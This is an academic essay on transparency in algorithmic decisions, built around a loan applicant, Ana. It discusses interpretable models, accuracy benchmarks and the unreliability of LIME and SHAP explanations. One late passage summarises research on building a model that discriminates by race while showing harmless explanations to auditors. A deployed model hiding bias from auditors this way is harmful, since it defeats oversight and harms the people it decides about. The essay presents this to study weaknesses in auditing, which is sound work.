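A loan officer may refuse Ana a loan because he dislikes her manner, yet sincerely tell her that her debt was the reason. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that much human decision-making has problems of this kind, and worry that people hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. They say, in a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, that people are often mistaken about their real motives and hide this by inventing reasons afterwards. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that critics make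 the same complaint about after-the-fact explanations of models.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill states the argument as two premises in order to reject it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

The second premise is hard to accept. If loan officers often give unreliable reasons, the lender could demand more from its officers instead of less from its software. The municipality in Brännström's study did something like this when it began to log its informal hiring decisions. A high standard may also be easier to meet with a model, because the lender can rerun Ana's case with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes, but it can't make an officer forget her and decide again.

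The first premise is also open to doubt, because even an invented reason can be useful to Ana. If the officer says that her debt was too high, she can show him that she has paid it off, and he then has to change his decision or admit to another reason. If she received only a score, she would have no stated reason to challenge. Buijsman makes the related point that others can judge the reasons someone gives even if these are an imperfect account of how that person decided.

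Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some kinds of situation. One reason to agree is scale, since a fault in the lender's model affects every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only those he handles.

### Accurate models and better decisions

Hatherley and colleagues argue, against London, that a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use his phrase. Patients benefit from a diagnosis only if doctors use it well. People sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform consistently well, especially if they are experts or if the algorithm seems opaque to them. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. In 2023, Hatherley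 and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even the most accurate medical AI systems had improved patients' health.

People can also trust a good system too much. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. The recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests they left more of the work to the AI.

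These findings are a serious problem for anybody who tests a model on its own and assumes that the benefits will follow, but less of a problem for London, who wants trials that compare a system with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Such a trial would include the cases in which doctors ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Buijsman cites a Swedish study of breast cancer screening that tested a radiologist and an AI system together in this way. They examined the scans independently, replacing the usual two radiologists, and either could flag a patient for follow-up. Screening took much less work and detected a larger share of cancers. Hatherley and colleagues don't reject black boxes outright, and expect that they could bring substantial benefits to medicine.

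### What would take the place of explanation

Under this view, Ana's lender would first have to run a trial. Lending trials have a difficulty that drug trials don't, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to some of them. Suppose it picks 200 applicants at random from those who scored below 60, half from the north of the city and half from the south, and gives them loans. If 140 default and 60 repay, the model was wrong about 30% of them. If 20 of those who repaid live in the north and 40 in the south, it was wrong about 20% of the northerners and 40% of the southerners. The lender would then know it had a problem, even if the model never used addresses and all its explanations looked reasonable.

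The lender would publish these error rates, and an independent auditor would check them, since the lender has an interest in making them look good. The lender would keep measuring them after launch because a model trained while interest rates were low, for instance, may underestimate defaults once rates rise. A named manager would be accountable for the results and have the power to suspend the model. Refused applicants could appeal to a person who could overturn the decision.

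All of this is also transparency, about the system rather than any single decision, so opponents of compulsory explanation can strongly support transparency in the broader sense. However, publishing an accuracy figure may not be enough to make people rely on a system sensibly. In another experiment that Buijsman cites, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and those told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time.

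Ana could learn from the published rates that the model is wrong about 40% of the people it refuses in her part of the city. She could use this to campaign against the model, but she still wouldn't know whether she was one of the 40%. Buijsman compares the view to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, on which a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But even a just procedure will produce some wrong verdicts, and courts let people appeal them.

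The measures would help even less if the bank had wrongly recorded that Ana missed payments. With the correct record, she would have scored 68 and passed. The model would have worked as intended on false information, so testing it might never reveal the error. An appeal could reveal it, but only if Ana or the loan officer knew to check the payments.

Buijsman suggests a way round this that doesn't require explaining the black box. At one health insurer, an AI system scores claims and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee evaluates the rest without AI and pays many of them, so anyone refused can ask a person for the reasons. Ana's lender could do the same by letting the model approve applicants but never refuse them. This would largely meet Robbins's concern, since few people demand an explanation for getting a loan. It would cost more than automatic refusals, and the lender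 would still have to check whether the model sent a disproportionate number of southerners for the slower review. The officer's reasons might also be rationalisations, but he would have had to look at the missed payments, and Ana could ask him which ones he meant.

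## The view that important decisions should use only models people can read, and its cost in accuracy

If Ana's lender went back to a scorecard, it would have no black box to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders, courts and hospitals should use only readable models for decisions that deeply affect people, and that they would usually lose little or no accuracy by doing so. Her claim about accuracy has held up fairly well against the black boxes common at the time, but it is less certain against a newer kind of model that now leads the benchmarks.

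### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of a black box's outputs. She says such explanations "must be wrong", because if one agreed with the black box in every case, the lender could use it instead. An explanation that is simpler than the black box must therefore describe it wrongly in some cases. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten, and Ana can't tell whether it is wrong for her.

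Even a model that reproduces a black box's outputs can misdescribe how the black box computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal record, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion may be wrong. Race correlates with age and criminal record in the data, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so a linear model could give race a weight that it doesn't have in COMPAS.

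This argument is sound against explanations that imitate a whole model, such as the surrogate scorecard an executive might read, but not against narrower statements. "Ana would pass with an income of 54" is exactly true of the lender's newer model, and much shorter than the model. Rudin separately objects that the most useful counterfactual is the one the applicant would find easiest to act on, and the lender doesn't know which that is. Ana may not know herself until she has tried to find a better-paid job. So Rudin has shown that no simple account of a black box can be both complete and correct, but finding out how often incomplete accounts mislead people requires measurement.

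Rudin's other reasons are more practical. Staff often know something that isn't in the database. If Ana missed her two payments while she was in hospital, a loan officer with the scorecard can see that they lowered her score by 20 points and decide how many to give back. With a black box, he would have to guess how much they mattered. Judges have this problem with COMPAS, which ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so they have to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out. COMPAS also uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error on file.

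### Four kinds of readable model

Developers usually make a model readable by restricting its form before they train it. For data in tables, four forms are common.

The first is the scorecard. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published one for predicting parole violations, which counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. Anyone who read it could see that line and object to it. Today a program called RiskSLIM can choose the lines and points from data. One of its scorecards predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release. It adds one point for at least two earlier arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24 on release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Two more lines cover other details of the arrest record. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 2 means 73.1%. If those two other lines don't change the total, a 22-year-old man with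 three earlier arrests scores 2, and a 45-year-old man with the same record scores 0.

To find a model like this, the program looks for the lowest value of:

error on past cases + λ × size of the model

The size is the number of lines, and λ is the penalty for adding one. Suppose the error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong, and λ is 0.01. A new line is then worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases, or 100 out of 10,000 past loans. The search is hard because the points must be whole numbers, but Rudin reports that it takes only minutes for a moderate number of inputs. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is easier but tends to give a less accurate scorecard.

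A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. Rudin gives one that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
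4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Doctors also use such rules. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, a study of children with torso injuries, limited each model to fewer than ten logical steps so that people could assess it in real time.

A decision tree is a set of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Older programs choose the questions one at a time and may end up with 200 where five would work as well. Newer ones search for the best small tree, which researchers call a sparse tree.

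Even a small tree can mislead a reader. Suppose the lender's tree first splits applicants by whether their income is below 35 thousand, and then, on both branches, refuses anyone with two missed payments. Ana's path reads "income below 35, two missed payments, refuse", which sounds as if her income counted against her, although the tree would have refused her at any income. *No silver bullet* argues that interpretable models need explaining too, and that nobody has rigorously defined what makes a model interpretable. That is a fair objection to calling a model readable because of its type. It is a weaker objection to Rudin's view, because she accepts that there can't be a single definition, and because anyone with the whole tree can discover that Ana's income made no difference.

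The last form is the additive model, which gives each input a curve instead of a fixed weight:

score = 50 + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments)

People read it by looking at the graphs. The debt curve could fall gently up to 10 thousand and steeply after that, which a single weight can't express. But separate curves can't represent the extra 12-point deduction in the lender's newer model, because it depends on debt and missed payments together. The model needs a term for the pair, f₄(debt, missed payments), which people can read as a coloured grid. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) includes such terms in its general formula for additive models. Ana's score is then 50 + 30 − 12 − 20 − 12 = 36, and she can look up every number on a graph.

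The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used program for building these models. It improves one curve at a time in many small steps and adds the pairs of inputs that help most. With 30 inputs there are 435 possible pairs, so a person may be able to check any one graph but not keep them all in mind. An EBM is much easier to read than a neural network, but it isn't readable in the way Ana's scorecard is.

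### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die was true of the data. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent these patients home without that care. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they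 worried that it had learned others that nobody had noticed.

Rich Caruana, who had trained that network, returned to the problem with colleagues in the 2015 paper *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. They trained an additive model on pneumonia patients, and its graphs again showed asthma, along with some other serious conditions, lowering the risk. This time, doctors could correct the graph for asthma without changing the rest of the model.

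This case is evidence against relying on testing instead of explanation. A test on past patients would not have exposed the fault, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. The case is weaker evidence against after-the-fact explanations, since a method such as SHAP might also have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The additive model's clearer advantage is that people can edit the parts they find to be wrong.

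Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested how much such editing can achieve. From Americans' answers to a health survey, their EBM identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the gap to about four percentage points; some remained because other inputs partly stood in for sex. When the researchers also adjusted the starting score for each group, the gap fell to about one point.

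However, setting different thresholds for men and women worked about as well, and it worked equally well on XGBoost, a popular black box that combines many decision trees. So fixing the disparity didn't require a readable model. The graphs did show that the disparity came from the way the model had combined sex with age, general health and smoking.

### Why one curve of accuracy against readability misleads

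People have reason to expect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, because a flexible model can represent every pattern that a simpler version of it can, and others as well. But flexible models can also learn chance patterns in their training data, so they don't always do better on new cases. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz connect the idea of a trade-off to a much older debate in statistics about simplicity and accuracy. They know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, and they think one would be hard to construct, partly because interpretability is such a vague concept.

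In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a well-known diagram of the trade-off between accuracy and readability. It shows types of model along a slope, with the most accurate being the hardest to read. Rudin objects that the diagram isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 neural network and conclude that readable models are inaccurate.

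The size of any accuracy gap also depends on the problem. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. A lender whose applicants differ mostly in income, debt and payment history may lose no accuracy by using an additive model.

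The picture of a trade-off between readability and accuracy also assumes that the data stay fixed. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

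It is just as doubtful that interpretable models are easier to understand. In a 2022 study of two public policy problems, Bell and colleagues measured explainability by asking people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they thought they understood it. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and people understood the black boxes as well as the supposedly interpretable models. One reason they suggest is that more information about a model can confuse people.

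Grote and Buchholz are cautious about studies of this kind because the participants are usually not experts, have little incentive to do well, and are new to the model. A loan officer who has used the same scorecard for five years might understand it far better. Still, a developer can't show that a model is readable just by naming its type.

### The Rashomon set

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate readable models often exist. It depends on the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The set contains all the models that do almost as well as the best one. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, gives the usual definition, which in words is:

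Rashomon set = all models with an error of at most (lowest error + ε)

Here ε (epsilon) is the loss of accuracy that we are willing to ignore. If the lender's best model misclassifies 14% of borrowers and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies 15% or fewer.

The set can be very large because the data are too limited to show which of the good models is best. Whether Ana repays may depend on whether she falls ill next year, which even a complex model can't predict from her application. Rudin argues that if many different models perform about equally well, a simpler model can probably approximate some of them closely, and may then belong to the set too. She suspects that large sets are common, since very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

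This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Grote and Buchholz report that Rudin and others later investigated the argument formally, and that its conclusion is limited to "many problems" with data in tables.

A large set could also include two scorecards that are equally accurate overall but disagree about Ana. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But a lender could also choose the one that looks most respectable. According to *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, additive models with similar accuracy can have significantly different curves. So a lender can truthfully show Ana the debt curve that led to her rejection, even though another equally accurate model would have counted her debt against her less.

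### Comparisons on data in tables

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model that people could read in full, and won a prize. She reports that the black boxes were no more accurate. A few such examples could be the result of luck or careful selection, so larger comparisons are more informative.

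Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did well at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, so a lender would have to try several. Billa and colleagues did not include black boxes, but they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, mainly of additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between readability and accuracy.

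Bin Tareaf and colleagues did include black boxes among the ten models they trained on survey answers from 442,067 people. They measured each model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who has not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Logistic regression, a standard linear model, scored 0.841, the EBM 0.843 and the best of the ten 0.844. These scores were measured after removing two inputs that people would mostly acquire after a diagnosis, such as a chest scan. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, so the choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model.

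TabArena is a public leaderboard that covers many more problems. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. A lead of 400 points means that a method should beat its rival on about ten datasets for every one it loses, and a random forest (another combination of decision trees) with default settings has a rating of 1,000. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings as they stood at the end of October 2026:

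| Method | Kind | All 51 datasets | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
| XGBoost | Combined decision trees | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Classification means predicting a category, such as repay or default, and regression means predicting a quantity. The last three rows use the strongest version of each method, which combines several tuned models and would be harder to read than a single one.

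On classification, XGBoost leads the EBM by only 63 points, which means it should win on about 59% of datasets. With default settings, the EBM is slightly ahead, with 1,245 points to XGBoost's 1,225. This supports Rudin for the kind of decision that Ana faces. The support is weaker for regression, where XGBoost should beat the EBM about 84% of the time, and it doesn't extend to plain linear models, which are well behind on both tasks.

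A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train in advance, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. The lender gives the network its past loans and Ana's application, and the network makes a prediction without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes such networks as opaque because they use the transformer architecture, which also underlies language models. LimiX-2 should beat the EBM on about 97% of the classification datasets. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by November a newer version of LimiX-2 had reached about 2,000 overall.

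These ratings measure how often a method wins, not by how much, so a model that won every time by a tiny margin would have a very high rating. Cheng and colleagues also report that, for classification, the error of the best method on each dataset is on average 22% lower than the EBM's, 20% lower than XGBoost's and 4% lower than LimiX-2's. For a yes-or-no problem, the error is one minus the AUROC. If an EBM has an AUROC of 0.80, cutting its error of 0.20 by 22% would raise the AUROC to about 0.84.

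Other comparisons suggest roughly similar gains. *TabTune* (2025) found that foundation models were typically two to four percentage points more accurate than combined decision trees. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a foundation model called TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost.

So foundation models have reopened the accuracy gap, at least on many benchmark datasets. This also weakens the argument from the Rashomon set, because the set is defined relative to the best model available. If a foundation model reduces the lowest error by three points and the set still includes only models within one point of the best, an additive model that used to be in the set may no longer qualify.

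The gap doesn't appear everywhere. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a heart disease dataset and on a diabetes dataset, where it scored 0.842 to XGBoost's 0.828. But XGBoost scored higher on two databases of intensive-care patients, with 0.819 to TabPFN-3's 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

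The EBM almost equalled the best foundation model on the heart attack survey, but that study tested only two foundation models, TabICL and TabPFN v2, and both are older. Their TabArena ratings for classification are 1,405 and 1,279, far below those of the current leaders. The study therefore doesn't show how LimiX-2 would do on the same survey. A lender would have to compare the models on its own loans.

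Researchers are also trying to make foundation models readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass. Another approach makes each prediction depend explicitly on particular past cases, so a lender could see which earlier borrowers counted most in the decision to refuse Ana. If either approach were as accurate as the leading models, much of this dispute would disappear.

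### Images, text and speech

Sparse trees and scorecards need inputs that mean something on their own, such as income or debt. A single pixel doesn't, so a rule such as "if pixel 4,012 is dark, predict cancer" would be useless even though it is short. Sound recordings and text raise similar problems. No model that people can read in full competes with neural networks on such data, and Rudin accepts that neural networks have brought major gains in recognising images.

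Rudin hopes to make neural networks partly readable. One design she worked on learns typical parts of training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow species. It then classifies a new photograph by adding up how closely its parts resemble these examples. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. According to Grote and Buchholz, a version for breast X-rays also comes close to the best results, and its method is closer to how a doctor reasons.

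But a person can read only the last step. The network still determines what counts as a resemblance, and nobody can follow how. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that calling the model interpretable changes the word's meaning from simplicity to built-in knowledge of the subject.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues more generally that readable models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who, like London, put results ahead of explanation and think doctors must use whatever works best for patients on average.

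Many decisions involve both kinds of data, and organisations can handle each kind separately. A lender could use a neural network to read Ana's scanned payslip and a scorecard to make the decision. She could then check the income the network extracted and see how many points it earned her.

### What a point of accuracy is worth

Suppose a lender decides 10,000 applications a year. Its best black box is right about 86% of them and its best scorecard about 85%. One percentage point of accuracy is 100 decisions, so the black box makes 1,400 mistakes and the scorecard 1,500. (A point of AUROC doesn't convert into decisions in this way.)

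Some of these mistakes are refusals caused by bad records, like the payments that Ana's bank may have recorded wrongly. Suppose that with the scorecard, 150 people see what counted against them and get the decision corrected. Suppose also that 80 people do so with the black box and after-the-fact explanations, and nobody does with the black box and no explanations.

| | Black box alone | Black box with explanations | Scorecard |
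|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes at first | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Corrected after complaints | 0 | 80 | 150 |
| Mistakes that remain | 1,400 | 1,320 | 1,350 |

The scorecard does better than the black box alone, but slightly worse than the black box with explanations. To make up for its lower accuracy, it has to expose at least 100 mistakes that the explanations would miss, and here it exposes only 70. Correcting a single fault in the scorecard could reverse this result. If someone reading it noticed that it penalised gaps in employment even when people had been on parental leave, and correcting this prevented another 60 wrong refusals, only 1,290 mistakes would remain.

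These figures are invented, and the lender would have to measure the real ones. With a gap of four points instead of one, the scorecard would have to make up for 400 mistakes, which seems unlikely unless its readers found a serious fault. With a gap of a tenth of a point, it would have to make up for only ten. The two models also help different people. Those whom the more accurate model correctly approves never find out that they benefited, whereas corrections go to people with the time and confidence to complain. Surveys have asked the public which side of the trade-off it prefers, but few respondents can know how large the gap is in a particular case.

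### Settling the trade-off without moral values

Many philosophers think that choosing between accuracy and interpretability always requires a moral judgement, because each choice exposes people to different risks. Grote and Buchholz argue that some cases can be settled on epistemic grounds alone, by considering only what helps us reach true beliefs. They say that a genuine trade-off exists only if the two aims conflict and the choice between them is hard, meaning that each option is better than the other in some respects.

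In the Florida arrest data, a short rule list does as well as COMPAS, so accuracy and readability don't conflict. For AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy clearly comes before readability, at least for now. Biologists want the most accurate predictions they can get, can check them by experiment, and are far from understanding how proteins fold. Researchers might later train a simpler model to imitate AlphaFold, although nobody has tried this yet.

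This works well at the two extremes. It doesn't help a lender whose black box is two points more accurate than any readable model, because the aims conflict and both matter. Deciding what a system is for can also involve a moral judgement. The biologists who use AlphaFold largely agree that they want accurate predictions, and proteins have no interests to weigh against theirs. But the lender wants to predict defaults, while Ana wants to know what to correct, and evidence about accuracy can't determine whose purpose should count for more.

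Rudin suggests a legal rule forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) discusses a version that would require the deployer to prove that no readable model is similarly accurate, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, qualify. That prediction now looks too confident. A lender using one of the leading foundation models might well be able to show that it is more accurate than any readable model. A rule that compares only accuracy would then let the lender use the black box, however much Ana needed to read the model.

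Rudin's weaker proposal would be more useful in that situation. It would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The public could then see whether the lender had given up readability for a tenth of a point of accuracy or for four points. The lender would have some incentive to put little effort into the readable model so that it looks bad. Companies that charge for each prediction would have a stronger incentive, since few customers would pay for a rule list they could copy onto a card. An auditor with access to the same loan data could guard against this by trying to build a better readable model.

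## Whether after-the-fact explanations are accurate enough to contest a decision

Suppose Ana's lender keeps its black-box model and sends her an explanation from a method such as LIME or SHAP. To contest her refusal with it, she needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. She also needs evidence that the model scored her wrongly, which even a faithful explanation does not by itself provide. Recent work casts doubt on whether these explanations can meet either need.

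### Methods that disagree about one prediction

One way to look for unfaithful explanations is to compare what several methods say about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who all used such methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They were more concerned when two methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether an input counted for or against someone. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing the same loan in another.

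Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the fraction of the top inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = number of inputs on both top-k lists ÷ k

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever type of model they explained. One measure of agreement is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If LIME and SHAP share three of their top five, for example, their agreement is 0.6. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely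 on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. LIME estimates how the score changes close to Ana, while SHAP divides up the gap between her and a reference applicant. Imagine an odd model that is identical to the scorecard except in how it treats income:

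| Income | Points under the scorecard | Points under the odd model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (Ana) | 30 | 30 |
| 32 | 32 | 28 |
| 34 | 34 | 26 |
| 40 (reference applicant) | 40 | 40 |

Under the odd model, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood would show that a higher income lowers Ana's score. SHAP would show that her income lowered her score by 10 points compared with the reference applicant, which most people would take to mean that a higher income would help. Both results are correct, but Ana would get very different advice depending on which one the lender sent her.

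### The same explanation for opposite models

Worse, Ana couldn't tell from the explanation whether earning more would raise or lower her score. In the table, SHAP gives her income a share of −10 under both the scorecard and the odd model, but earning 2 thousand more would gain her 2 points under one and lose her 2 under the other.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this problem applies to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the reference. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's share depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

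Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "more income would raise this score" and "more income would lower it". They ask how often a reader would choose correctly in the worst case across all the models the lender might be using. If these include models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading the shares is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A positive share doesn't imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and a share of zero doesn't imply that changing the input would make no difference. Yet in one study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on the overall result.

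A method that fails in the worst case may still usually work, and the lender's model may not be one on which it fails. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If Ana wants to know whether earning 2 thousand more would help, the lender can enter an income of 32 thousand and look at the score.

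### When an explanation rules anything out

At the end of November 2026, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, published a more general result, which also covers counterfactuals. They start from what the recipient already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree with at most five levels of questions. Let F be the set of all models that fit this description. Once Ana learns her score, she can narrow F down, and once she receives an explanation she may be able to narrow it further:

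F-predict = all models in F that give Ana her score

F-explain = all models in F-predict for which her explanation would also be correct

An explanation can shrink the set of possible models without being useful. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its slope at Ana's income is almost certainly zero. If the lender tells her this, she can exclude trees that jump at exactly 30,000, but a tree that jumps at 30,001 is still possible. Günther and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, based on the scores a model could give to other applicants drawn at random. An explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, there is some chance that a model in F-predict could produce a set of scores that no model in F-explain could. If the explanation is uninformative, every set of scores that was possible for those applicants before Ana read it is still possible afterwards.

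Their results for four kinds of explanation depend on how complicated the model could be. (An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "applicants with two missed payments and a debt above 10 are refused", together with the share of matching cases for which it holds.)

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output at Ana's inputs | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its steepness | The slope is limited and can't change quickly |
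| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | The model is a tree with a known limit on its depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that need not be the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the output can't change quickly and the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |

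In additive models, SHAP correctly recovers the contribution of each curve, so Ana could learn exactly how much her debt of 12 thousand counted against her. But if the debt curve may jump anywhere, she learns nothing about how a debt of 11.9 thousand would count. An explanation can therefore be true but uninformative, and Günther and colleagues show that no finite number of explanations fixes this.

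The lender could fix this in two ways. It could tell Ana something about the model as a whole, such as the depth of its trees or how quickly its scores can change. Or it could give her a stronger explanation, such as a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the closest one. She would then know that any applicant more similar to her than the one in the counterfactual would also have been refused. But most programs that search for counterfactuals can't guarantee this, because they stop at one that is reasonably close.

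The theorems support Rudin's suspicion that explanations are dependable mainly when the model is already simple, but they don't show how dependable a typical explanation is. SHAP counts as informative under this definition whenever depth has a fixed limit, even one of a thousand levels, at which an explanation might exclude almost nothing. Günther and colleagues don't settle how much information an explanation carries or how much people need. Their definition also concerns applicants drawn at random, whereas Ana may care about one particular case. "You would pass with an income of 54" may be uninformative in their sense, but she can still rely on it if her income rises to 54 and nothing else changes.

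### Explanations that hide a bias

These problems arise even if the lender is honest, but a dishonest lender can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to build a model that discriminates by race against real people while LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of it. They tested this on several real datasets, including the COMPAS records. Both methods work by running the model on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person, so a lender can hide the discrimination by making the model behave differently on those cases.

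An auditor could still detect the bias by comparing outcomes for real applicants of different races, but Ana couldn't, because she sees only her own explanation.

### Same prediction, different reasons

Even if every explanation were honest and faithful, Ana would be learning only about the model the lender happened to choose, and another model might have refused her for different reasons. To measure how often this happens, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and one linear model on each of 24 datasets. The comparison covered 93,510 pairs of SHAP explanations, all from cases where the five models made the same prediction (about 68% of the total).

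The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the pairs. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and a linear one. In a subset of 20 datasets, about 77% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three inputs, which are the ones people would notice most. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both kinds of model rated as high-risk, the main reason for the rating was prior convictions in XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age in the linear model.

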